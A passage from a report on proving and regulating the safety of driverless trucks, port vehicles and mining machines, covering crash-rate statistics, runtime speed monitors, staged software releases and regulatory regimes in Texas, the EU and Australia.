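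Some of the other standards have changed since the Global Mining Guidelines Group recommended them in 2021. ISO 21448 became a full standard in 2022, and UL 4600 reached its third edition in 2023. The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and a revision has been in preparation. These three editions may no longer be current, so a buyer should specify the edition in the contract.

In 2021 the group also found that standards dealt poorly with machine learning. Two documents have since addressed part of that gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report on AI and functional safety, so it offers information but sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. Neither specifies how well a port's machine-learning camera system must perform to be accepted as safe.

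Following a standard isn't enough on its own. The group advises operators to check first that they are using the equipment as its makers intended, and that the standard brings the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

### How many miles are enough?

A simpler way to show safety might be to run the vehicles and count the accidents. The trouble is that serious accidents are rare. If they happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

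e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%. Then rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

r ≈ 3 / n

Aurora reports more than 500,000 driverless miles. If none of them included a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on its fatal crash rate is about 3 / 500,000, or 600 per 100 million miles. US government figures for recent years put the rate for large trucks at somewhat under two per 100 million miles. With 1.7 as a working figure, Aurora's record can't rule out a fatal crash rate about 350 times that of large trucks.

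Aurora's trucks may still be safe, but their record is too short to show it. An average fleet with human drivers would have a 99% chance of covering 500,000 miles without a fatal crash, and a fleet ten times as dangerous would still have a 92% chance.

| Miles without a fatal crash | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 600 |
| 10 million | 30 |
| 100 million | 3 |
| 176 million | 1.7 |

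Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. If each covered 200,000 miles a year, they would take about four and a half years to reach 176 million miles. One fatal crash in that time, even if another driver caused it, would raise the target to about 279 million miles.

The national rate includes roads other than highways. Limited-access highways tend to have fewer fatal crashes per mile, so a fair comparison for Aurora's highway driving would probably need a lower rate and even more miles.

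The calculation also assumes that the same system drove all the miles. Aurora (2026) announced its fourth software release since it began driverless service in April 2025. If the 500,000 miles were split evenly among four releases, each would have 125,000, and the bound for each release would be 2,400 per 100 million miles.

A company shouldn't have to discard all its earlier miles after every update. An update that improves lane-keeping at night may leave braking unaffected, so earlier miles can still support a claim about braking if the company shows that the update didn't change it. A new operating domain is a bigger problem. Aurora's fourth release allows driverless trips in rain, fog and strong wind, but miles driven mostly in good weather provide little evidence of safety in fog. The company says bad weather had constrained its driverless work in Texas about 40% of the time in the previous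 year.

By the same arithmetic, a port needs three million vehicle hours without a serious injury to show with 95% confidence that such injuries happen less than once in a million vehicle hours. The fleet of 100 vehicles in the earlier example would take five years to run that many hours.

Near misses and hard braking happen often enough to give results in weeks, and an operator should count them. They are weaker evidence about deaths, because automation can reduce one kind of incident while leaving another unchanged. Mileage is most useful for showing that a system is worse than expected, since a few serious accidents in the first million miles would be strong evidence of that.

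### Putting a simple monitor around a learned controller

Engineers can't list every situation in which a learned controller might choose badly, but they can limit what its choices do. A monitor is a small, separate program that checks each command and replaces it if it would break a fixed rule. Suppose the rule is that the vehicle must always be able to stop before the nearest obstacle. If d is the distance to the obstacle, T is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration, the highest speed the monitor can allow is

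v = −aT + √(a²T² + 2ad)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds, a deceleration of 2 m/s² and an obstacle 10 m away, the speed limit is 5.4 m/s, or about 19 km/h. If the obstacle is 5 m away, the limit falls to about 13 km/h. If the learned controller commands 25 km/h in either case, the monitor cuts the speed, regardless of how the controller computed that command.

An engineer can check this rule completely because it has only three inputs and a few lines of code. The Global Mining Guidelines Group recommends much the same approach. It doubts that learned software can be credited with a large reduction in risk, and says that independent, predictable software or entirely different measures, such as mechanical ones, should provide the protection instead. The speed limit on each van in the parcel depot works this way.

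However, the proof covers only the rule, and the rule can be given wrong inputs. The distance should come from a sensor separate from the controller's, and preferably of a different kind, for the same reason that a reactor's shutdown system needs its own sensors.

The braking figure can be wrong too. If oil on the paving halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², a vehicle that the monitor allowed to travel at 19 km/h hits the obstacle at nearly 14 km/h. Assuming the worst surface the vehicle is likely to meet would be safer, but it would slow the vehicle everywhere. Managers who need containers moved faster may ask for a higher figure, so changing it should need the same approval as changing the brakes.

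Sometimes the monitor works correctly but still acts too late. For example, a person who steps out from behind a container 3 m ahead only counts as an obstacle once they appear. The remedy is to treat the blind corner itself as an obstacle, so that the vehicle slows down before reaching it.

A monitor of this kind also needs a safe action to fall back on. Where stopping isn't enough, as on a highway or in a reactor, calculating how long a safe way out will remain available may take a model nearly as complicated as the controller. Nobody has a formula as simple as stopping distance for an AI agent that can send emails and edit maintenance calendars.

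### Simulation, releases and changes

Simulation lets engineers test situations that are rare or too dangerous to stage. They can send a simulated child into the road 10,000 times, at slightly different speeds and in different light. Aurora reports that it ran more than four million tests before approving its fourth release. Kodiak credits its in-house simulator, Breakpoint, with making validation faster and cheaper, according to Benzinga's *Kodiak AI Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

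A total of four million simulated tests means little unless readers know how the company chose them and what counted as a pass. The tests can't go into the 3/n formula either, unless the situations they cover occur in the same proportions as on the road and the simulator is accurate. Engineers can check its accuracy by using it to predict the result of a real trial beforehand. If the simulated vehicle stops in 10 m on wet paving and the real one takes 14 m, every simulated result that depends on braking is in doubt.

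The safest way to begin real operation is in stages. Aurora has widened its operating domain this way, one release at a time. At a port, the operator might begin with one vehicle and a safety driver, then run five vehicles inside a fence, and move on from each stage only after meeting conditions written down in advance. Writing them down matters because people may relax them during the project, as happened with the acceptance tests at Auckland.

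Operators also need to install software updates in stages. Suppose an operator tests new software on five of its 100 vehicles for a week, for a total of 700 vehicle hours. A bug that occurs once every 200 vehicle hours has a 97% chance of appearing in the test. A bug that occurs once every 20,000 vehicle hours has only a 3% chance, but it will appear about every ten days once all 100 vehicles have the software and each works 20 hours a day. A trial on a few vehicles therefore catches common bugs, but to deal with rare ones the operator still needs monitors and a quick way to restore the old version.

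The Global Mining Guidelines Group calls for new verification tests, updated documents and a procedure for undoing the change after any software upgrade, and it wants access limited to authorised people. Recognising a change may be harder, because new tyres, a repainted lane or a different radio channel can each undermine a claim in the safety case without any change to the software. A new map can do the same. Aurora says that after a person drives a new route once, its algorithms can now produce much of the map with little or no human help. This speeds up expansion, but several mine accidents began with a map that didn't match the ground, so somebody should check the new map against the road before a truck uses it.

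Independent review is the main protection against a team persuading itself that its site is safe enough. The reviewer shouldn't report to the manager whose bonus depends on the opening date, and needs to see the failed tests as well as the final ones. It is useful to ask the reviewer to argue that the system is unsafe. If the reviewer's best attempt finds only faults that the team has already dealt with, that is better evidence of safety than the reviewer's signature. However, an outside reviewer knows the site less well and can miss things that any crane operator would notice.

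### What outsiders can check

Aurora published an outline of its safety case in 2021. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five other claims support it: the vehicles drive proficiently, they respond safely to faults, the company keeps improving them, they can withstand misuse and attack, and the company is trustworthy. A reader can see from the outline whether Aurora has left out a whole category of danger. To check whether the claims are true, a reader would need test results and records of near misses and of every time a person stepped in, which outsiders mostly don't have.

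The exemption that lets stopped driverless trucks use warning lights instead of triangles rests on a narrow claim, which was recently disputed. Aurora says it showed that the lights would probably be at least as safe as triangles. The Truck Safety Coalition opposed the exemption and complained to the regulator of "such a scarcity of information" about the technology as a whole, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. Both could have a point. An independent laboratory can measure how far away drivers notice a light and publish the answer within months, but it can't measure how a truck will behave in its next 100 million miles.

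Some companies publish a score instead. Kodiak's readiness measure had risen from 96% to 99% by its third-quarter results, shortly before it planned to launch long-haul trucks with nobody in the cab. The score could be the same whether the missing 1% was a training manual, which could probably wait a week, or a test of the backup brakes, which should be done before the launch.

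## Who oversees these systems, and what regime would be adequate?

A regulator can demand evidence that the public never sees, but only for the part of a route it regulates. A container that crosses a port, a public road and a chemical park comes under several regulators, and usually none of them has to check how the parts of the route interact.

### One container, several authorities

Suppose driverless machines carry a container of flammable liquid from a ship to a chemical plant. The table shows who would be responsible at each step in Texas and in Germany.

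| Step | Main duty holder | Authorities in Texas | Authorities in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quay and yard | Terminal operator | OSHA for workers' safety, Coast Guard for port security | State labour inspectors, and the federal cyber-security office |
| Public road | Company running the truck | State motor vehicle department and police, and two federal agencies, for hauliers (FMCSA) and vehicles (NHTSA) | Federal motor authority for the vehicle, state authority for the area where it may drive |
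| Private roads in the park | Park operator | OSHA | State labour inspectors |
| Chemical plant | Plant operator | OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency | State authority for major hazards |

Responsibility passes to a different party at each gate, and the machine's legal category may also change. In the EU, a yard vehicle that never leaves the terminal counts as machinery, while a truck approved for the road comes under separate vehicle law.

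Some laws require neighbours to cooperate, such as the EU rule that employers who share a workplace must coordinate their safety measures. But neither Texas nor the EU has a general rule that makes a terminal, a haulier and a chemical plant assess their connections together. Suppose the terminal's software rejects a driverless truck's booking and the truck stops in the entrance, with other trucks queuing behind it onto the highway. Both companies could have done everything the law requires even if the terminal's risk assessment ends at its gate and the haulier's assumes that the gate opens.

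### What Texas requires

Texas relies mainly on the operator's own statements. A 2025 state act, *S.B. No. 2807*, requires companies to have an authorisation to carry goods or passengers commercially on Texas roads without a human driver. The requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The authorisation is free and doesn't expire.

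The company or manufacturer states in writing that each vehicle has a recording device, complies with federal law, is registered and insured, and can obey traffic law and reach a stable stop if its driving system fails. The company also certifies that it has given the state's Department of Public Safety a plan that explains to emergency crews how to contact support staff, tell whether the software is driving and tow the truck. If the application is complete, the department "shall approve" it.

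The act doesn't require test results or a safety case. Aurora had an outside firm, Edge Case, review its safety case, and Lockridge reports that the firm found it well structured. A company that skipped such a review could get the same authorisation.

The act defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle who controls at least part of the driving, and it counts monitoring the road as part of driving. Kodiak's safety drivers on the Laredo route therefore probably qualify, while an observer who only rides along probably doesn't.

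The department can suspend an authorisation immediately if the company fails to keep its documents up to date. It has to move more slowly when a truck is dangerous:

1. It sends the company its evidence and allows a reasonable time to fix the problem.
2. If the company doesn't certify that it has fixed the problem, the department issues a decision.
3. The company has 10 days to request a review, and the department then has 10 days to complete it.
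4. The suspension takes effect only when the decision is final.

A truck that the department considers likely to cause serious injury could therefore keep its authorisation throughout the repair period and for up to 20 days after it. The company can then request a hearing, and the authorisation returns automatically if the state doesn't hold one within 60 days. Under the act, the 60 days run from the final decision, but Texas DMV counts them from its own request for a hearing.

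Police can still enforce traffic law at the roadside, and the company receives any ticket. Federal agencies have their own powers, including vehicle recalls. But the Texas DMV relies partly on outsiders to notice danger. *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (Texas DMV, 2026) announced a complaint process for the public, and the department says it is unlikely to act unless serious injury or death could result.

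The act also bars local authorities from regulating how automated vehicles operate, so hauliers follow one set of rules across the state. This is an advantage on a route that crosses dozens of towns. Houston's port authority is also a public body, so it is unclear how far it could restrict driverless trucks beyond setting terms for entry to its own terminals.

The best argument for the Texas approach is that a small department probably couldn't judge a complicated safety case, and a slow review could delay trucks that are safer than human drivers. California has been more cautious. It lifted its ban on heavy automated vehicles in April 2026 but still requires a safety driver behind the wheel during testing, according to Dnistran's *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*.

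### Federal truck rules

US federal rules for hauliers assume that a truck has a driver. The Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles on 3 September 2026, but the strategy creates no binding obligations (Fischer, 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*). The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) is still drafting rules on how companies should operate, inspect, repair and maintain automated trucks, according to *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026).

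The transport secretary wants Congress to make safety management systems mandatory and set up national data sharing, Holland & Knight (2026) reports. He also wants a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws. On 26 June, the federal vehicle regulator, NHTSA, withdrew a proposed voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies could have stayed out of that programme, but it might have given the regulator practice in examining safety evidence.

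Until the new rules arrive, companies need exemptions from the old ones. Aurora may use cab lights instead of warning triangles under an exemption that runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031 and also covers other companies' highly automated trucks. FMCSA rejected Aurora's first request in 2024 because it lacked the monitoring needed to ensure safety, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). A van driver has challenged Aurora's earlier waivers in court, but on 5 October the court refused to suspend them while it considers the case.

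The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association pointed out that cab lights may not work if the truck is on its side. FMCSA replied that triangles can fall over too, and that it had no data showing the lights fail more often. The second argument is weak, because a lack of data doesn't show that the two are equally reliable. The agency could settle the question by having companies record every roadside stop and whether the lights worked.

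NHTSA has also proposed standards for cyan lamps that show when software is driving, with comments open until 26 November. The lamps would be optional for manufacturers, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. Making the lamps compulsory would give police and tow-truck crews one signal to look for on every make of truck.

### What EU law covers

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive. It will cover new yard vehicles and cranes, but generally not trucks approved for public roads. A driverless machine must work in an enclosed, protected area or be able to detect people and obstacles. It also needs a supervisory function. The supervisor may use this to restart the machine remotely only when they can see the area where it moves, directly or through cameras.

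Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves before applying the CE mark. They must involve an outside body when a safety function uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", but it is debatable whether this includes software that stops learning before sale. Machines that work together under one control system can count as a single machine, so a supplier who delivers a complete automated yard may have to assess how its parts interact. A terminal that buys its cranes, vehicles and software separately may become the manufacturer of the whole without realising it.

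The EU's AI Act has a high-risk category for critical infrastructure, with duties that now start on 2 December 2027. The category covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It doesn't include ports, railways or chemical plants. A terminal's site controller is therefore probably outside the category, but it could cover software that manages traffic on a public road near the port, or a safety component in an industrial park's electricity or heating network.

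Even software in this category wouldn't need an outside assessment, because its provider can normally check its own compliance. The European Commission can add uses to the areas the act already lists, so it could probably include ports without a completely new law.

The EU's cyber-security law, the NIS2 Directive, which each member state puts into its own law, covers port managers and companies that operate equipment in ports, except most small firms. Those covered must manage risks from their suppliers, keep backups and plan for recovery. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. In the United States, Coast Guard rules that took effect in July 2025 require port facilities to hold two cyber drills a year and to submit a cyber-security plan by July 2027.

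The EU's major-hazard law, the Seveso III Directive, comes closest to regulating the connections between companies. It applies to sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances. Authorities must identify groups of sites where an accident at one could make an accident at another more likely or more serious. The operators must then exchange information and account for the combined danger in their safety and emergency plans. Operators of the most hazardous sites must also write a safety report for the authority to examine.

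The duty to plan with neighbours may not cover the container of flammable liquid until it enters the chemical site, because the directive excludes transport and the temporary storage that goes with it, including loading at docks outside the sites it covers. Other rules govern dangerous goods in transit. The directive also deals only with releases, fires and explosions, so two plants that could cut off each other's steam may have no duty to plan for that unless losing steam could cause such an accident.

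### Western Australia's site plans

Mine operators, equipment makers and the regulator together drafted *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum. A mine operator that wants to introduce driverless machines submits a plan for the site, or an addendum to the existing one, before starting.

The plan describes what the system does, where automated and manual areas meet, how the machines fail and how staff will test them. It also includes a detailed risk assessment, a training programme and an emergency plan. The controls should make the mine at least as safe as a conventional one, even after a loss of communications.

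The code divides the work between builders and operators. Builders, the companies that design, supply and install the system, tell the operator which risks remain and how the machines will respond. The operator includes this information in its own safety plan, trains staff, controls changes and checks that any radios or computers it supplies meet the builder's requirements. The two sides should agree in writing who does what. At Auckland, such an agreement might have made it clear much earlier that the port carried the risk of integrating the software.

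A company can use methods other than those in the code if they are at least as safe, but a court may treat the code as evidence of what the company should have known. Inspectors can also refer to the code when they order a company to make improvements or stop work.

The code lists among its dangers a failure to turn a "virtual intersection" into a real one on the ground, which happened before the water cart collision in Report 226. The collision was in 2014, a year before the code, so the code may reflect lessons from it. The code also warned about approaching failed machines and restarting them remotely. The near miss in Report 286 still happened years later, because naming a hazard doesn't ensure that night-shift staff will recognise it.

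The code leaves out trains and remote operations centres. A port version would have to include the control room, since people there can send a vehicle across a worker's path. It would also need to cover the terminal operating system and visiting trucks.

The code's legal basis also changed in March 2022, when Western Australia moved mine safety to a new work safety law. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, a web page updated in February 2025, still describes the plan's approval under the 1994 act. It is unconfirmed whether the approval step remains in the same form.

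Approving a plan doesn't show that staff follow it. *Principal hazard* (2025), from the New South Wales Resources Regulator, lists five controls against collisions that the regulator's assessment programme will focus on: mine layout, separation of people from vehicles, collision avoidance, suitable autonomous systems, and verified isolation of machines. A port inspector could use nearly the same list.

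### Rail accreditation

Australian railways need accreditation from ONRSR, the national rail safety regulator. An operator has to show that it has the competence and capacity to manage its risks, and a safety management system covering matters such as maintenance, training and emergencies. The regulator can audit the operator, and can attach conditions to the accreditation or suspend it.

The most useful idea for freight sites is the interface agreement. When one company runs trains on another's track, the two companies must identify the risks they create for each other and agree how to manage them. Railways and road authorities have a similar duty at public level crossings. A terminal, its hauliers and a chemical park could make similar agreements about gates, queues, shared radio networks and the recovery of stopped trucks.

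Accreditation mainly tests whether a company can manage safety, so a regulator may never examine the override that later causes a collision. Rio Tinto's railway was under this regime when the AutoHaul collision happened in 2024.

### The dockworkers' contract

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have limited port automation through their labour contract. The International Longshoremen's Association and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, agreed a six-year contract after a three-day strike in October 2024. It runs until 30 September 2030 and bars fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, subject to terms on staffing and job protection.

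The union wants to protect jobs and sees semi-automated cranes as a step towards removing people altogether. In June 2024 it broke off talks over an automatic gate at Mobile, Alabama, which it said processed trucks without its members. It also disputes that automation makes ports more productive, and figures from existing automated terminals give that view some support. It warns too that connected equipment is open to cyberattack.

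The employers say that they need modern equipment to move more containers through ports with little room to expand, and that higher volumes can create more work for union members. This argument is stronger for stacking cranes, which pack containers closely, than for driverless vehicles, which mostly replace drivers.

The contract is unusually strong as a safety measure in one respect, because the people who enforce it work at the terminal every day and can notice changes that an inspector would miss. But the parties negotiated it mainly over jobs and pay, and they could trade any limit away in 2030. The ban is also vague as a rule about supervision, because one person who oversees 20 cranes and occasionally presses a button arguably provides human interaction. Other terms, such as crew sizes, would determine whether anyone has time to respond.

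### Four regimes and three failures

The rules described so far follow four approaches, though laws often mix them. The table gives a judgement on whether each approach would probably have exposed, in time, the weakness behind each of three earlier failures.

| Regime | Unmarked intersection in Report 226 | AutoHaul collision | Nagoya shutdown | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product certification | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not | Tests for each product and major new version |
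| Operator self-declaration | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Little for operators, but regulators learn of problems late |
| Site permit based on a reviewed safety case | Probably | Possibly | Probably, if it covers computers and recovery | Months of expert work, partly repeated after major changes |
| Fixed limits on automation or staffing | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly | Lost savings, and more people near heavy machines |

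Certifiers would have examined the truck in Report 226, but the main weakness was the mine's process for releasing new roads. Certification could have helped with AutoHaul if the union is right that controllers sent a driverless train an override meant for a crewed one, because a tester could have tried sending that override. Certifying the cranes at Nagoya would have revealed nothing about the shared terminal operating system.

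Self-declaration does worst because all three operators could honestly have declared that their systems worked. It is adequate for simple facts that somebody can check later, such as whether a company has insurance or a recording device. It also lets a regulator with few staff cover many companies.

A reviewer of a site permit would have had a good chance of finding the problem in Report 226 by following one new road from the planner's screen to the signs on the ground. It is less certain that a reviewer would have found the problem at AutoHaul. They might have looked closely at recovery procedures, but the accredited railway already had a safety management system when the collision happened. At Nagoya, the reviewer would have needed to ask what happens when all five terminals lose the same system. If the permit covered only injuries, the reviewer might never have asked, because the port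 can stop without hurting anybody.

Fixed limits can prevent an accident without exposing its cause. A driver in the truck or the train might have avoided either collision, but the unmarked intersection and the faulty override procedure would have remained. At Nagoya, a staffing rule backed by drills might have shown how much depended on people who remembered the manual methods. A blanket ban also keeps people in dangerous jobs, even where automation would have protected them.

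These verdicts benefit from hindsight, because anyone who has read Report 226 knows to look for missing signs. A fair test would give reviewers the plans of several sites without telling them which later had accidents, then measure how often they found the weakness.

A site permit still looks like the best basis for overseeing a large port or industrial park, because it is the only one of the four regimes that directly covers the connections between machines, people and software. It should build on the other three. With certified machines, the reviewer doesn't have to test every brake. Operators can declare routine facts themselves, and fixed limits make sense for a few hazards, such as entering an area with moving vehicles.

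The cost per container depends heavily on the size of the site. Suppose a safety case and its review cost $3 million, and keeping the case up to date costs $500,000 a year. Over ten years that is $8 million, or 80 cents a container at a terminal handling a million containers a year and $80 a container at a depot handling 10,000. Small sites therefore need a simpler safety case, perhaps based on a standard layout that a regulator has already reviewed. For trucks on public highways, the permit would have to cover a route and its depots, since nobody controls the whole route.

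### The powers a regulator would need

A permit is of little use if nobody is responsible for the whole site. At a terminal, the operator is the obvious duty holder. The choice is harder in an industrial park, because the park operator may own the roads and pipes but can't tell a chemical company how to run its reactor. The permit could make the park operator responsible for the shared systems and for a register of interface agreements, with the power to close a road or cut off a service if a plant breaks an agreement. Each plant would stay responsible for its own process, so that companies couldn't shift the blame for it to the park operator.

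Incident reporting should include events in which nobody was hurt. Under the code from Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, a mine has to report a machine that moves without a command or fails to stop, but not one that fails to start. That exemption is sensible for a single machine, but when 30 vehicles won't start, people may have to walk among them, so sites should report the total number of such failures each month. They should also report how often remote staff step in, as well as vehicle hours. Without the hours, the regulator can't distinguish six uncommanded movements in 600,000 vehicle hours from six in 60,000.

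Investigations work best when the investigators don't also prosecute, because staff can then admit mistakes more freely. Investigators should also be independent of the regulator that approved the site, since it may have missed the weakness that led to the incident. After the AutoHaul collision, the only body that appears to have followed up was ONRSR, the rail safety regulator, which also enforces the law. A law could require an independent investigation whenever a driverless machine hits an occupied vehicle or comes close to people during recovery, with the findings published within a year. It could also require operators to preserve their logs and the exact version of the software involved.

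Requiring the regulator to approve every software update in advance would be slow and could make a site less safe. Suppose a fault causes one near miss in every 1,000 vehicle hours. A fleet of 100 vehicles working 20 hours a day would have two near misses a day, so waiting 30 days for the regulator to approve the repair would allow about 60 more. It would be better to let the operator install an urgent repair at once, under a lower speed limit if necessary, and have a reviewer examine it afterwards. The regulator should approve a change in advance when it lets vehicles go faster, work in new weather conditions or share space with people for the first time, or when it alters how they restart.

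The operator should also have to practise working without its main system. The Coast Guard's twice-yearly cyber drills are a good start, but staff could pass one by making telephone calls, without moving a container. The regulator should ask for a drill with the site controller switched off and see the measured results. This drill would interrupt some work and carries its own risks, so staff should first practise on a small part of the yard.

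Somebody needs the authority to stop operations quickly. In Australia, inspectors can prohibit dangerous work on the spot, and a trained health and safety representative can direct workers to stop if they face a serious and immediate risk. The EU's major-hazard law requires authorities to prohibit the use of a site whose protective measures are seriously deficient. Texas's motor vehicle department has no comparable emergency power over an authorised truck, although it can immediately suspend the authorisation over out-of-date paperwork.

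Companies reasonably fear that an official could close a port by mistake. The law could let an inspector stop a machine, a lane or a software version for 72 hours. After that, the regulator would have to defend the order before an independent tribunal. The stop should cover as little as possible, and at a chemical plant it must allow a controlled shutdown.
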